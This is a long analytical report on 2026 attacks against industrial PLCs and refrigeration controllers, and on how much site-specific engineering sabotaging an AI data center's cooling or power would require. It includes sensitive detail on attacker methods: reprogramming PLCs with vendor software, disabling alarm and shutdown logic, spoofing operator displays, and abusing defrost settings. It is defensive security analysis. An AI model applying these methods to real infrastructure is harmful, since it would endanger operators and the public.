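The advisory, AA26-097A, came out on April 7, 2026, and the agencies expanded it on July 22. It describes Iranian-affiliated attackers who have disrupted PLCs in the government, water and energy sectors since at least March. They targeted Rockwell Automation's CompactLogix and Micro850, Siemens' S7-1200 and Schneider Electric's Modicon M340, and the agencies suspect they also targeted other makes. None of the named PLCs appears on the published lists of Pipedream's targets.

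The attackers connected to the victims' PLCs with the manufacturers' own engineering software: Rockwell's Studio 5000, Siemens' TIA Portal and Schneider Electric's EcoStruxure Control Expert. They ran it on rented servers abroad. The advisory reports no new vulnerability in the products and describes the PLCs as misconfigured and exposed to the internet. In one case the attackers also installed remote-access software on victims' modems, which many remote sites use to connect their equipment.

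The agencies give no total for the 2026 victims. They mention operational disruption and financial loss in "a few cases", so many of the intrusions may have had little effect. They describe the targeting as opportunistic because the attackers' traffic targeted several manufacturers' protocols. Unlike TRITON's developers, these attackers seem to have looked for exposed PLCs first and worked with whatever they found.

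Engineering software saves an attacker a lot of programming. TRITON's developers had to write their own implementation of a protocol, and Pipedream's developers made mistakes in theirs. The manufacturer's engineering software already communicates properly with its controllers, and the manufacturer keeps it up to date. It therefore provides protocol transfer to every PLC it supports, and device transfer wherever the PLC accepts changes. A password, an access list or a physical key in the "run" position may prevent those changes.

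Studio 5000 also programs Rockwell's larger ControlLogix PLCs, which are not on the advisory's list of victims but run the building management system in Rockwell's own data center example.

### What a stolen project file reveals

After connecting, the attackers copied project files from the PLCs to their own servers. In Assante and Lee's model, attackers look for such information on office networks and at suppliers. Here, the attackers could read it from the controllers they were targeting.

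A project file shows how the program uses each value, which a Modbus connection alone doesn't. If the engineers gave the variables readable names, an outsider can work out many of those uses in an afternoon.

The file also gives the attacker a working program to edit. Changing one part of it is much easier than writing a replacement, which would have to handle everything the original did to keep the plant running. The attacker can then test the edited program on a PLC of the same model in a laboratory and find some mistakes before anyone at the site could notice them.

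Dragos expected most of the effort of reusing TRITON to go into adapting the tool and writing a program. Attackers who use engineering software can skip most of the adaptation, and stolen project files reduce the programming work.

But a project file describes only one controller's program, so the attacker would still have to learn about standby equipment and manual controls from other sources. A copy taken from the PLC may also lack comments and drawings the engineers kept on their own computers. An attacker can use a laboratory PLC to check that an edited program runs, but not to find out how quickly the water in a real building warms up.

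### The program that kept working

At one US victim, the FBI analyzed a project file that the attackers had altered and loaded into the PLC. The file kept the logic that downstream equipment needed, but the attackers had added logic that overrode the instructions for keeping the process within safe limits.

The 2023 attackers replaced whole programs, which was likely to stop a victim's equipment from doing its normal job and lead someone to investigate. Operators don't have that reason to investigate when a program still does its job. The agencies also found that changes in the 2026 campaign had disabled shutdown and alarm logic, which let systems enter unsafe conditions without warning operators. In some cases the attackers also altered the values on operators' displays.

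TRITON allegedly had a similar purpose, but it required custom malware for one kind of safety controller. In the 2026 case, the protective instructions were in an ordinary PLC, and the attackers could change them with commercial software. The case is therefore relevant to data center owners who have never bought a safety controller.

The altered program is good evidence of device transfer. It also suggests that someone had studied the site's program closely enough to find the protective parts. But this evidence comes from a single victim, and the advisory doesn't identify the process, specify how long the work took or report a resulting accident. The case can't show that these attackers could produce a chosen physical result whenever they wanted.

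In July, the agencies added advice about reusable blocks of code, which Rockwell calls Add-On Instructions. An engineer might write one block for a pump and use it for every identical pump in the plant. A change to the block then affects all of them, and someone who compares only the main program with an old copy could miss the change.

The advice on recovery carries a similar risk. Turning a PLC's key to "run" prevents remote changes, but it also locks in the current program, even if that program is malicious. The agencies therefore tell owners to check the program first, and to make sure a backup contains no malicious logic before they restore it. Both checks require a trusted copy, and for a PLC inside a purchased machine, the machine's manufacturer may be the only one who has it.

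### Rented servers as engineering workstations

Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (November 30, 2026), researched with Siemens' product security team, gives more detail on how the attackers worked. It attributes the campaign to CyberAv3ngers and reports targets in the US and UK water and energy sectors.

According to IntelFusions' summary of the research, CyberAv3ngers spent 18 months assembling and rotating rented servers with commercial engineering software installed. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) reports more than 65 servers from six European hosting companies. Many were copies of the same Windows installation. Each month from March to June 2026, the group added software to the same server in Switzerland for another manufacturer's equipment or another industrial protocol.

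The FBI lists that Swiss server's address among those the attackers used, with dates from January to July 2026. The match supports Unit 42's account, although its researchers may have started from the FBI's list. The earliest address on the FBI's list dates from January 2025, which also fits a build-up of about 18 months. IntelFusions says the group leased some servers more than two years before the government's advisory. If so, those servers may originally have had another purpose.

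The servers did much of what an attack toolkit does. To support another make of controller, this group could install another commercial program, whereas Pipedream's developers would have to write and test a new module. The group could also copy the server and discard it once defenders had blocked its address. The approach still took money, organization and a year and a half, but the work was mostly system administration, which far more people can do than the reverse engineering behind TRITON.

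It also leaves defenders less to find. The attackers installed nothing on the victims' computers that antivirus software might recognize, and IntelFusions notes that their connections could look like an engineer's authorized work. A connection's source reveals more than its content, since a plant's engineers rarely connect from a foreign hosting company. The FBI and its partners recommend rules that let a PLC communicate only with expected machines. Unit 42 also found a digital certificate that helps identify the group's servers, but the group can replace the certificate now that the certificate's name is public.

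Manufacturers might be able to help detect attackers. Assante and Lee suggested that governments watch for unusual purchases of industrial equipment, but an attacker who targets live PLCs may not need to buy any. Engineering software often requires a license, however, and ThreatRoundup reports licensing software on the Swiss server. A manufacturer that saw its product running on dozens of rented servers would have a reason to ask who the customer was, although this wouldn't work against pirated copies.

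### What the PLC campaign means for a data center

The campaign fills a gap in Pipedream's coverage that matters for data centers, some of which run their central cooling or electrical systems on Rockwell or Siemens PLCs. An intruder on a network that can reach such a PLC could communicate with it, and in many cases reprogram it, without special malware.

A well-run data center keeps its PLCs on a private network. The campaign offers the least evidence about getting onto that network, because the victims' PLCs were open to the internet.

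Attackers looking for any exposed PLC would pass over a campus that exposes none. Attackers targeting that campus in particular would need another way in, perhaps through a contractor's remote connection. They might then find engineering software and the site's project files already on a workstation. The TRITON group reached the refinery's safety controllers in a similar way, but the attackers described in the advisory didn't need such a route to reach any of the 2026 PLC victims.

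As with Schneider Electric, a shared Unitronics name doesn't mean that an attack on one device will work on another. The attacks that began in 2023 are weak evidence about a coolant distribution unit (CDU) on a private network. The CDU's manufacturer may also have chosen a different Unitronics model and set a password.

### Compressors in Israel

The attacks on refrigeration are closer to an attack on data center cooling, because they were meant to warm something that should have stayed cold. NPR's *A new cold war* (2026) traces the series back to Israel, where a small chain of kosher grocery stores appears to have been an early target in March.

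In May, attackers hit a large Israeli food plant. Its office printers printed threatening messages, and employees found malware meant to erase data on company computers. An engineer then smelled smoke from the industrial freezers. The compressors, which circulate the refrigerant, were beyond repair and the food had spoiled. The plant stopped for more than a week while it waited for parts from abroad.

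Omri Segev Moyal, head of Profero, the company that investigated, told NPR that the intruders had changed the freezer controllers' settings, including safety limits, and disabled alerts. They began with simple changes, then tried many configurations in a short time until the compressors failed. Moyal attributes the speed partly to AI.

If Moyal is right, the attackers learned about the freezers by experimenting on them. An intruder who can do this needs less advance study and no identical equipment to practice on. But experiments on live machinery cause unusual temperatures and noises, and in this case they succeeded at night with the alerts off. A data center staffed around the clock should have a better chance of noticing, provided that some of its temperature alarms don't depend on the controller under attack.

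The attackers at the plant still used malware against the office computers, where it could delete data. They needed only the controllers' own settings to attack the freezers.

### Supermarkets in France and beyond

On the night of October 11, attackers changed the defrost settings of refrigeration controllers at about 700 French sites, according to *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), a statement by C4, the French government's center for coordinating responses to cyber crises. Freezers need to warm up briefly now and then to melt the ice inside them. The attackers set this routine function to high temperatures, which ruined large amounts of food and started fires in at least 15 cases.

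Most of the sites belonged to supermarket groups, including Carrefour, Leclerc and Intermarché. C4 also knows of small butchers, a slaughterhouse and food factories among the victims. NPR reported lower early counts from the retailers, of 150 to 200 Intermarché stores and nearly 100 Coopérative U stores, but those covered only two groups.

A second wave followed on the night of November 1. *The Cold Chain on Fire*, an analysis by the French security company Sekoia, reports that it hit around a dozen European countries, with the same methods and results. gHale's *Refrigeration Targeted in Attacks, Feds Issue Warning* (2026) had listed seven countries a few days earlier, from Ireland to Estonia. According to Sekoia, someone also reprogrammed cold rooms at three sites of France's national blood service to reach 110 °C on the night of the second wave, but staff intervened.

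An incident in the United States may belong to the series. The Yeshiva World's *CYBER SABOTAGE?*, which relays a Reuters report, describes a Pentagon investigation into whether a cyberattack caused refrigeration failures in late August at grocery stores on at least six military bases.

### Why one change worked at so many sites

Many of the French stores used supervisory controllers from Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer. *Frigo d'importance vitale* (Doriane, 2026) explains that these controllers oversee all the refrigeration in a building. Staff can use a web page to watch the equipment, read alarms and change temperature set points remotely.

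Danfoss had therefore already done much of the engineering an attacker would otherwise have to do. A defrost setting has the same name and function in every store with the same controller. The stores also had similar freezers with similar contents. Once the attackers had found a change that spoiled food in one store, they could expect it to work in the next. They reached 700 sites in about a night, which suggests that they automated the changes.

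This is the strongest public example of process transfer, and it happened on a large scale. The attackers needed similar controllers that ran a similar process and that owners had left open to attack, but they didn't need a toolkit that could handle many kinds of equipment.

This explanation fits other parts of the series less well. Poireault (2026), in *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers*, reported that at least two French supermarkets with Dixell controllers had also lost food. The attackers could evidently handle more than one make of controller, though perhaps at far fewer sites.

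C4 also links the October attack to the simultaneous targeting of Schneider Electric equipment at several small French hydroelectric plants, where the effects were "moderate". One possible reason is that a hydroelectric plant has no ready-made setting as convenient for an attacker as a freezer's defrost temperature. C4's account is too brief to rule out other reasons, such as better protection or less interest from the attackers.

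### Flaws, fixes and official warnings

The French attack was large but may have been technically simple. Le Monde Informatique's *Frigos de supermarchés piratés* reports that ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, ruled out a sophisticated attack and pointed to basic security failings.

The manufacturers had known about weaknesses before October. The trade publication Cooling Post reports that the security company Claroty had found vulnerabilities in Danfoss and Copeland controllers the year before, along with thousands of management pages open to the internet. Both companies quickly issued new firmware, according to Climate Control News' *firmware issued to secure controllers*.

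Sekoia describes the Danfoss controllers in the attacks as unpatched, so the updates might have protected many stores. But the staff of a small shop may not know that its freezers have firmware, or who should update it. Patches would have helped much less against the PLC campaign, because the attackers mostly used functions that engineers need.

Danfoss may also have a critical new flaw to fix. Industrial Cyber Brief's *Danfoss warns of critical flaw in fridge controllers* (2026), an automated summary of a news report from late November, mentions alerts about it from both Danfoss and CISA. The summary names no product versions and doesn't connect the flaw with the attacks.

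Governments began warning owners in November. i24NEWS' *Israel issues cyber warning to supermarket chains following attacks in Europe* (2026) reports that Israel's National Cyber Directorate urged companies on November 2 to protect their refrigeration. Three days later, CISA, the FBI and three US departments published a fact sheet on attacks against industrial refrigeration worldwide.

gHale lists the fact sheet's advice, which includes taking controllers off the public internet, applying patches and reviewing the range of set points that a controller will accept. Data center owners can use the last item too. A controller that refuses an absurd temperature would have blocked some of these changes, as long as an intruder couldn't also change the limits, which Moyal says happened in Israel.

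IntelFusions' *US agencies warn hackers target refrigeration controllers* (2026) notes that the fact sheet identifies no manufacturer, specific vulnerability or attacker. The fact sheet lists healthcare, food, chemicals and transportation as sectors that rely on such systems. The parts that either outlet reports include nothing specific about data centers.

### Who was responsible

France has made the firmest attribution. On November 9, C4, whose members include ANSSI and two French intelligence services, blamed the October attack on Shahid Kaveh, a unit of the IRGC's cyber command. C4 says the unit uses several public identities, including CyberAv3ngers and Cyber Isnaad Front. Moyal had already attributed the attack on the Israeli food plant to Cyber Isnaad Front, based on forensic data and the group's own claims.

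If both are right, the same Iranian unit attacked Unitronics PLCs in 2023 and refrigeration controllers in 2026. The FBI also treats CyberAv3ngers and the Shahid Kaveh Group as the same organization, but it attributes the 2026 PLC campaign only to "Iranian-affiliated" attackers, while Unit 42 names CyberAv3ngers.

Responsibility for the other refrigeration attacks is less certain. In early November, NPR described the attackers in the United States and Europe as still unidentified. C4's later statement established the French government's view of the October attack. Sekoia found that the November wave used the same methods as the October attack, which suggests the same attackers. But the October attack had received three weeks of publicity by then, so another group could have copied it. Investigators had not yet confirmed that the US military stores were attacked.

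How much we can learn about transfer from the two campaigns depends on who ran them. If a single unit moved from water utilities to freezers, it changed industries without developing a toolkit for each, and might do so again. If several independent groups were responsible, that would be worse in another respect, because it would mean more people can carry out this kind of attack.

### How far a supermarket resembles a data center

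Supermarkets and data centers both depend on cooling equipment, which they buy in quantity. Chillers have compressors, as industrial freezers do, and a data center campus may have dozens of identical CDUs with the same settings in the same places. Someone who learned to misuse one CDU could probably reuse that knowledge on the rest, much as the attackers did across French stores.

How well an attack would carry over to another campus depends on the controller. Machines with fixed, factory-written menus are more like the Danfoss systems. If engineers wrote their own PLC program, attackers may need to study each site separately.

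But the October method itself would have little use in a typical chilled-water plant. The plant keeps its water above freezing, so it normally has no defrost cycle to misuse. It usually has several chillers and pumps, with spares that start when one stops. To cut off cooling to the servers, an attacker would have to affect enough of them and prevent staff from taking over by hand. A supermarket, by contrast, may depend on one supervisory controller to keep its food cold at night, and nobody may check it until morning.

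The consequences differ too. Food that warms up for several hours is lost, whereas an overheating server normally slows down or switches itself off, so an interruption is more likely than equipment damage. But a densely packed AI rack can overheat within minutes of losing its coolant, which leaves staff much less time to respond than they would have with a freezer.

The Israeli case shows that attackers can target the cooling machinery itself. Replacement compressors took more than a week to arrive at the food plant, and large chillers contain parts that few owners keep in stock. Spare chillers protect a data center against such an attack only if the same intruder can't reach them too. An owner can check this by finding out which chillers share a network, a password or a remote maintenance connection.

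No public account of these two campaigns describes an attack on a data center's power or cooling controls. An unreported case is possible, because the advisory doesn't name its victims and "government facilities" could include buildings with server rooms. The known victims are utilities, municipal bodies, food businesses and a blood service. These cases show that attackers don't need a special toolkit when controllers are exposed, but none involved getting past a data center's separate networks and backup cooling.

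## How much site-specific engineering would an attack on one AI campus still need?

An attacker who only wants to set off alarms or stop a pump may need little beyond access and a way to change one controller. Stopping the computing on a whole campus at a chosen time would take a close study of that campus, and breaking its equipment would usually take more. No known toolkit includes that knowledge, but an attacker could reuse much of what they learned about one hall if the operator has built the same hall many times.

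### What an outsider has to learn

Green and colleagues call the necessary knowledge "process comprehension", meaning an understanding of all the machinery and software that let a plant deliver its service safely. They studied it on a small laboratory water system with two tanks, a PLC, an operator's display and a separate unit for remote monitoring. Their hypothetical attacker wanted to flood one tank without anyone noticing. Even for this attack, no single document or device contained all the information needed.

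An attacker would have to know what equipment the data center has. A press release may name a product, but the site may use another version of it, and operators add and replace machines. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) found that the more complex version of Stuxnet fitted the enrichment plant at Natanz so closely that any change in configuration might have made the malware fail. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each group. Stolen drawings of an AI campus can go out of date if the campus is still adding halls.

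The attacker also needs to know what the numbers in each controller mean. Green and colleagues describe matching these numbers to physical equipment as one of the most time-consuming parts of the work. The manufacturer's documents won't fully explain them, because a pump speed of 60 percent that is normal on a July afternoon might be unusual on a January night.

The control program determines how a controller responds when a value changes. It may ignore the change, correct it or start another machine to compensate. A stolen project file can reveal how one controller would respond, but a campus has many programs that affect one another.

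Even an attacker who understands every program may not know how much redundancy would limit the damage. A hall that needs four chillers may have five, and the fifth may start automatically or wait for a technician. At Natanz, according to Langner, centrifuges broke so often that Iran built a system to isolate the broken ones while the rest kept running. Losing a few more would hardly have affected production.

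Independent protections can be harder to discover because some don't appear in any program. The laboratory water system had physical one-way valves, and Green and colleagues note that an attacker might have to change their goal because of them. Dragos made a related point about safety systems in 2017. Someone who wants to cause damage has to know where no other physical safeguard would prevent it.

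Attackers also need a way to test their work. Langner concluded that Stuxnet's developers must have had a working group of centrifuges filled with uranium gas, because empty centrifuges respond differently. Someone planning to attack a data center could buy a PLC and perhaps a coolant distribution unit, but a realistic test of a whole hall would require a cooling plant and megawatts of heat. Without these, the attacker has to rely on calculations or test the attack on the victim's equipment, as the intruders at the Israeli food plant did.

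Hiding an attack adds to this work. Green and colleagues explain that a hidden attack must also feed false data to the operators' displays and data-recording systems. Langner estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding it. Attackers who don't mind being noticed can skip this effort.

The laboratory study is good evidence of the kinds of information an attacker needs. It doesn't show how long an outsider would take to collect that information, because the researchers analyzed a system they had set up themselves.

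### What Stuxnet cost and achieved

The *Stuxnet Dossier*, by the security company Symantec, gives a rare staffing estimate for an attack of this kind. It suggests that five to ten core developers may have worked for six months, a total of 30 to 60 person-months, not counting managers and quality testers. Symantec's announcement of the dossier, titled *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, also excludes the people who would have set up test systems to mirror the plant.

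The estimate therefore omits much of the site-specific engineering. Langner believes Stuxnet required a state's resources, above all for testing but also for gathering intelligence and getting into the plant. He doubts that anyone could have learned enough about the plant from its network traffic and computers alone.

Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, more than a tenth of the largest number installed at Natanz, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*. Langner argues that the attackers deliberately limited the damage to make it look like poor reliability. He adds that in the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock. In his view, destroying all the running machines at once would have delayed the nuclear program by two years at most,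 about the same delay he attributes to Stuxnet.

Data centers should be easier to study than Natanz was, because companies sell the equipment openly and publish manuals for it, and testing it doesn't require uranium. But small changes in pressure or speed could harm the centrifuges at Natanz. Most power and cooling equipment tolerates larger deviations, so an attacker would have to make bigger changes for longer, and staff would be more likely to notice. Stuxnet is therefore a useful guide to the kinds of work involved, but a poor basis for estimating how many person-months an attack on a data center would take.

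### From a nuisance to lasting damage

A nuisance is a problem staff must handle while the servers keep running, such as a false alarm, a blank display or a pump that stops while its standby takes over. Causing one may require only that the toolkit work on a single controller. Green and colleagues think attackers without detailed knowledge are unlikely to achieve more than disruption that operators detect immediately.

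To slow or stop a site's servers through its cooling or power equipment, an attacker normally has to disable more units than the site has spares for, and keep them out of service for longer than the staff need to respond. This requires understanding the site's redundancy and how quickly the hall heats up. Timing the interruption is harder still, because spare capacity varies with the weather and the servers' workload.

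An attacker can sometimes cause an interruption with less engineering because the staff stop the equipment themselves. Dragos warned in 2017 that an unexplained change to a safety system can make operators doubt the system, and they may reduce or stop production while they investigate. Data center staff who no longer trusted their cooling controls might likewise shut down a hall. How long the interruption lasted would depend on how soon they could establish which readings and programs were sound.

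Lasting damage means broken equipment that the owner has to repair or replace. The attacker would have to know how far and for how long a machine can run outside its normal limits, and what would stop it before it broke.

A more serious outcome generally takes more engineering, but attackers can cause one by accident, as the TRITON team apparently did when it shut down the refinery. More engineering makes the result more predictable, which matters a great deal to a government that wants a particular effect on a particular day, but less to a group that would be satisfied with any visible harm.

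### What limits the consequences

Backup capacity mainly protects against interruptions. A hall with one spare chiller should lose a chiller without affecting the servers. Losing two might affect them, although the remaining chillers could be enough on a cool day or with a lighter workload.

Nozomi Networks' *Data Center Infrastructure* describes a transmission line fault in Northern Virginia on July 10, 2024, that caused about 1,500 megawatts of data center load to switch to backup power almost simultaneously. The sudden drop in demand raised the grid's frequency and voltage, and operators had to intervene. The event is evidence that backup systems can respond quickly on a large scale. It also suggests that many sites react to the same disturbance in much the same way, so failures at separate facilities may not be independent.

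Backup capacity can also make an attack less attractive. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) models how attackers decide whether to continue and argues that the later stages of an attack become less appealing as its likely impact falls. An attacker who expects a standby pump to start has less reason to spend weeks learning how to stop the main one.

Manual operation can shorten an interruption. If a technician can run a pump from a switch on its own panel, the hall may keep its cooling while engineers examine the PLC. This works only if the switch bypasses the compromised controller and the site has enough trained people to run every affected hall by hand.

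A hardwired interlock is a circuit that prevents or stops an unsafe operation without relying on a network message or a PLC program. For example, a flow switch might cut power to a chiller's compressor when water stops moving through the chiller. An intruder couldn't reprogram that circuit. If they stopped the water, the interlock would protect the chiller from damage, but the facility would still lose some cooling.

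Servers have a similar safeguard because they slow down or switch off when they overheat. This normally works without the building's control system, so an intruder in the cooling controls can't simply turn it off. Nozomi Networks writes that operators may have only 15 to 20 minutes after a cooling failure before heat damages the servers beyond repair. It gives no source for that figure and doesn't seem to account for automatic shutdown.

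Thermal shutdown doesn't protect the computing in progress or the pumps, chillers and electrical equipment outside the rack. Operators publish little about the interlocks and manual controls at individual campuses, so outsiders can't tell how consistently the industry uses them.

### Identical halls, shared contractors and reference designs

Reusing one hall design saves an operator design work and would save an attacker some too. Langner argued in 2013 that modern power plants, substations and chemical plants use similar control systems from a few suppliers, sometimes in identical configurations. An engineer who knows one plant can therefore apply most of that knowledge at another with the same product and version. Langner expected attackers to exploit this by accepting a less reliable attack in exchange for many more targets.

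Green and colleagues agree that a simple attack might spread across an organization that uses the same device everywhere. But they conclude that more precise attacks would require process comprehension "on a facility-to-facility basis", because treatment plants of the same type differ in size, equipment and age.

These views differ largely on how similar real plants are. The French supermarket case supports Langner, since one kind of settings change worked at hundreds of sites, though changing a defrost setting is about as simple as an attack can get. Halls on one AI campus are probably more alike than waterworks in different towns, but two campuses with different owners may have little in common beyond the servers.

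Shared contractors can make sites more alike than their owners realize. An integrator, the company that connects and programs a site's controllers, often reuses code and naming conventions across customers. *PCaaD* (2021) suggests that common library functions in control programs could let attackers automate some of the study that each site otherwise requires. An integrator may also keep project files for several campuses, so one theft from its office could reveal a lot about all of them.

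Published reference designs also make sites more similar. Schneider Electric announced two in September 2025 for AI data centers with Nvidia's chips. In CRN's *Schneider Electric, Nvidia Form Design Partnership For Massive AI Deployments*, a company spokesman called them "playbooks" and said they give operators one framework for managing power, cooling and workloads.

From a design like this, an outsider can learn which types of equipment a hall probably has, how they connect and how much spare capacity is typical, but not the site's passwords, the settings its engineers chose or the changes builders made during construction. The design also doesn't show which controllers a site has, because Schneider Electric's design for power and cooling controls can work with a range of products, according to Facilities Dive.

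Facilities Dive also reports that this design builds on the company's digital twins, computer models that replicate an AI data center and simulate its operation. Owners can use a digital twin to test a change before they make it. An accurate one would also help an attacker test an attack, partly replacing the hard-to-build test hall. Owners should protect digital twins at least as carefully as project files.

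Standard designs also help defenders. Engineers can examine one hall thoroughly and apply the fixes to the others, and staff who have practiced manual operation in one hall can do it in the rest. A campus with many unusual systems may be harder for outsiders to understand, but its own technicians could also struggle with them in an emergency.

### A simple model of repeated designs

A formula can illustrate how repetition affects the engineering:

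effort = F + V × c

F is the shared work, such as developing the tools. V is the number of distinct control designs, and c is the work of studying one design and fitting an attack to it. The table applies the formula to twenty halls. All the numbers are invented, and the units don't stand for weeks or dollars.

| Designs among the twenty halls | F = 10, c = 5 | Less common work: F = 2, c = 5 | Less work per design: F = 10, c = 2 |
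|---|---|---|---|
| One | 15 | 7 | 12 |
| Four | 30 | 22 | 18 |
| Twenty | 110 | 102 | 50 |

With F = 10 and c = 5, twenty identical halls take 15 units of work, the same as a single hall. If the twenty halls have four different designs, the work doubles to 30 units.

Toolkits and the manufacturers' engineering software mostly reduce F. In the table, reducing F from 10 to 2 cuts the effort by more than half when the halls are identical, but by only 7 percent when every hall is different. Stolen project files and clearly labeled values mostly reduce c, which matters more on a varied campus. An operator therefore has more reason to worry about new tools if its halls are identical, and about leaked documents if it has many designs.

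The model omits access and detection. If each hall has its own isolated network, the attacker may need twenty separate ways in, even though the halls share a design. Each attempt also gives defenders another chance to notice the attack.

The work per design would also vary. It would be higher for causing damage than for causing a nuisance, and lower for a design that resembles one the attacker already knows. V is uncertain too, since halls that were identical when they opened may differ after a few years of repairs and updates. An attacker who assumed they were still the same could fail in some of them.

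For most campuses, separating the halls' networks is probably a better investment than making every hall different, because it makes one intrusion less useful while leaving the machinery standardized. If every hall were different, operators would have to stock more kinds of spare parts, test more updates and train staff on more systems, and the added complexity could itself cause failures.

### Would sabotage be cheap?

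Some writers on AI and national security think that sabotaging an AI data center would be cheap. Gladstone AI, a company that studies the security risks of AI, estimates in its report *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion facility out of service for more than six months. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* repeated the warning that relatively cheap attacks could disable such sites for months.

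Gladstone AI's team visited a data center in November 2024 with former special forces and intelligence personnel. One of them judged that a physical strike could destroy a key component for less than $20,000, and the data center's head of security estimated that repairs would take at least six months. These figures don't measure the cost of attacking a control system.

People with relevant experience made both judgments, but readers can't check the cost estimate because the public version of the report leaves out the method. The estimate could also become outdated quickly. According to the report, simple, inexpensive additions to the building could block the cheapest versions of the attack.

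Concern about physical attacks extends beyond Gladstone AI. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites a survey in which 61 percent of professionals named physical security as a leading threat to US data centers, up from 40 percent in 2024. Physical security ranked above ransomware and other cyber threats. The survey is evidence of industry concern, but it doesn't show what an attack would cost.

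Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) based a different argument on what governments would be willing to do. According to Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they forecast that great powers would fear for their survival if a rival were about to build an AI that exceeded human abilities in every strategically important field. These powers would therefore try to stop the rival with cyberattacks on its data centers, or even physical strikes on its computing and energy infrastructure. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the argument against its critics.

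This argument can hold even if sabotage is expensive, because a government that feared for its survival could pay for an effort as large as Stuxnet, including the test equipment. The argument gives a plausible reason why a state might do the site-specific engineering, but it doesn't measure how much engineering a data center would require.

OT specialists tend to stress how much work an attack takes at each site. Assante and Lee write that an attack's impact depends partly on how familiar the attackers are with control systems and automated processes. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* assumes that attackers can get through the first stage with ready-made tools but will need extensive reconnaissance before the next. Because these assumptions are built into a simulation, the simulation can't be evidence for them.

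The specialists' better evidence comes from real malware and laboratory systems. They have examined code that failed on slightly different equipment and traced what an attacker would have to know to flood a tank. Some work for companies that sell OT security and would benefit from making attacks look easy, so their emphasis on the difficulty is somewhat more credible.

But none of that evidence comes from a data center, and the best-documented cases, Stuxnet and TRITON, were unusually ambitious. An attacker who wants a quick and obvious interruption may need less work than those attacks did. Langner, himself an OT specialist, argued that attacks on ordinary infrastructure would not require a state's resources, because attackers could choose standardized targets and would not need secrecy. The refrigeration attacks of 2026 partly support his argument, although the French government attributes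 the largest of them to a state.

The two groups are mostly discussing different attacks, so they disagree less than it first appears. Breaking equipment at a data center in person can be cheap even when causing the same damage through its controllers from another country is expensive. Policymakers shouldn't cite Gladstone AI's figures as the price of a cyberattack, or treat Stuxnet as proof that data centers are safe from saboteurs.

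The engineering could still be worthwhile even if a physical attack is cheap. A physical attack requires bringing people or equipment to the site, while a network intruder can work from abroad and may be harder to identify. Gladstone AI recommends making sabotage traceable so that the threat of retaliation is credible.

There is no well-founded public estimate of how many person-months of engineering it would take to attack an AI campus through its controllers. Symantec's estimate of 30 to 60 person-months is for Stuxnet's core developers, and subtracting the half that Langner attributes to secrecy would combine two rough guesses about a different kind of plant. An operator could get a better figure by hiring a team to study an isolated copy of one hall's control system, without inside documents, and recording the hours each part of the work took. That figure would be measured, though it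 would apply only to that design and team.

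## Is AI reducing the engineering needed?

AI is almost certainly reducing the work of writing software and reading documents. There is much less evidence that it can supply the facts about a particular site or replace tests on real machinery. In the best-documented attacks of 2026, AI helped intruders write tools and find industrial systems. In the one case where AI may have helped cause physical damage, an investigator inferred its role from the attackers' speed.

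### The August advisory on Siemens PLCs

On August 19, 2026, five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write software for Siemens S7 PLCs. The National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy (DOE) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) signed the advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (AA26-231A). Copia, which sells backup software for PLC programs, calls it the first US joint advisory to make attackers' use of AI its central finding.

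The advisory covers the S7-200, S7-300, S7-400, S7-1200 and S7-1500 families, including the S7-1500 F-series safety controllers. The agencies don't report that anyone has changed a safety program. Pipedream couldn't change one on the Omron safety controller that Dragos tested.

According to the agencies, the attackers look for exposed PLCs with internet scanning services and use AI to turn public information about the PLCs' weaknesses into scripts. The scripts are meant to gain access, obtain passwords or put a PLC out of service, among other purposes. Some can read and change a PLC's stored values and program. They imitate legitimate monitoring tools, so a security team might see one and ignore it.

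The agencies judge that the attackers are "likely" conducting reconnaissance and developing capabilities for later disruption. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* (Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, 2026) also describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, not confirmed destructive attacks. The advisory does not identify the attackers, so it is unclear whether they are the people who began reprogramming PLCs in March.

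The agencies write that AI is "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time that attackers need, but they give no figures for either and don't explain how they know that AI generated the scripts. The scripts use an open-source library that already communicates with S7 PLCs. AI wrote programs around this existing protocol code, which saved the attackers less work than writing the protocol code itself would have.

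The advisory contains nothing specific to data centers, but some data centers use Siemens PLCs for building management and power monitoring. Scripts like these could probably communicate with those PLCs from a network that can reach them. As in the PLC campaign that began in March, the attackers have concentrated on PLCs that owners left exposed or poorly separated from other networks.

### Did AI help destroy the compressors in Israel?

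Moyal, who investigated the attack on the Israeli food plant, bases his claim about AI on the intruders' speed. He told NPR's McLaughlin that they went "almost like magic" from playing with the system to understanding its configuration, and then tried so many configurations that "it wasn't human".

The number and timing of the changes are good evidence of automation, but not necessarily of AI, because a short script can run through a list of settings faster than any person. The speed may even suggest that the attackers weren't learning from each attempt. Pressures and temperatures take time to respond, so if the settings changed faster than the machinery could react, the attackers would have learned little about the effect of any one change.

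Practice could also explain the quick progress. The same series of attacks seems to have included an Israeli grocery chain two months earlier. Danfoss reports similar attacks on 40 stores in Israel and 16 supermarkets in Russia in 2022, according to Security Buzz's *AI Finds Refrigeration Flaws in Hours as Known Vulnerabilities Leave Supermarkets Exposed* (2026). People who had already worked on refrigeration controllers or studied the manuals would look like fast learners to an investigator who saw only the last night.

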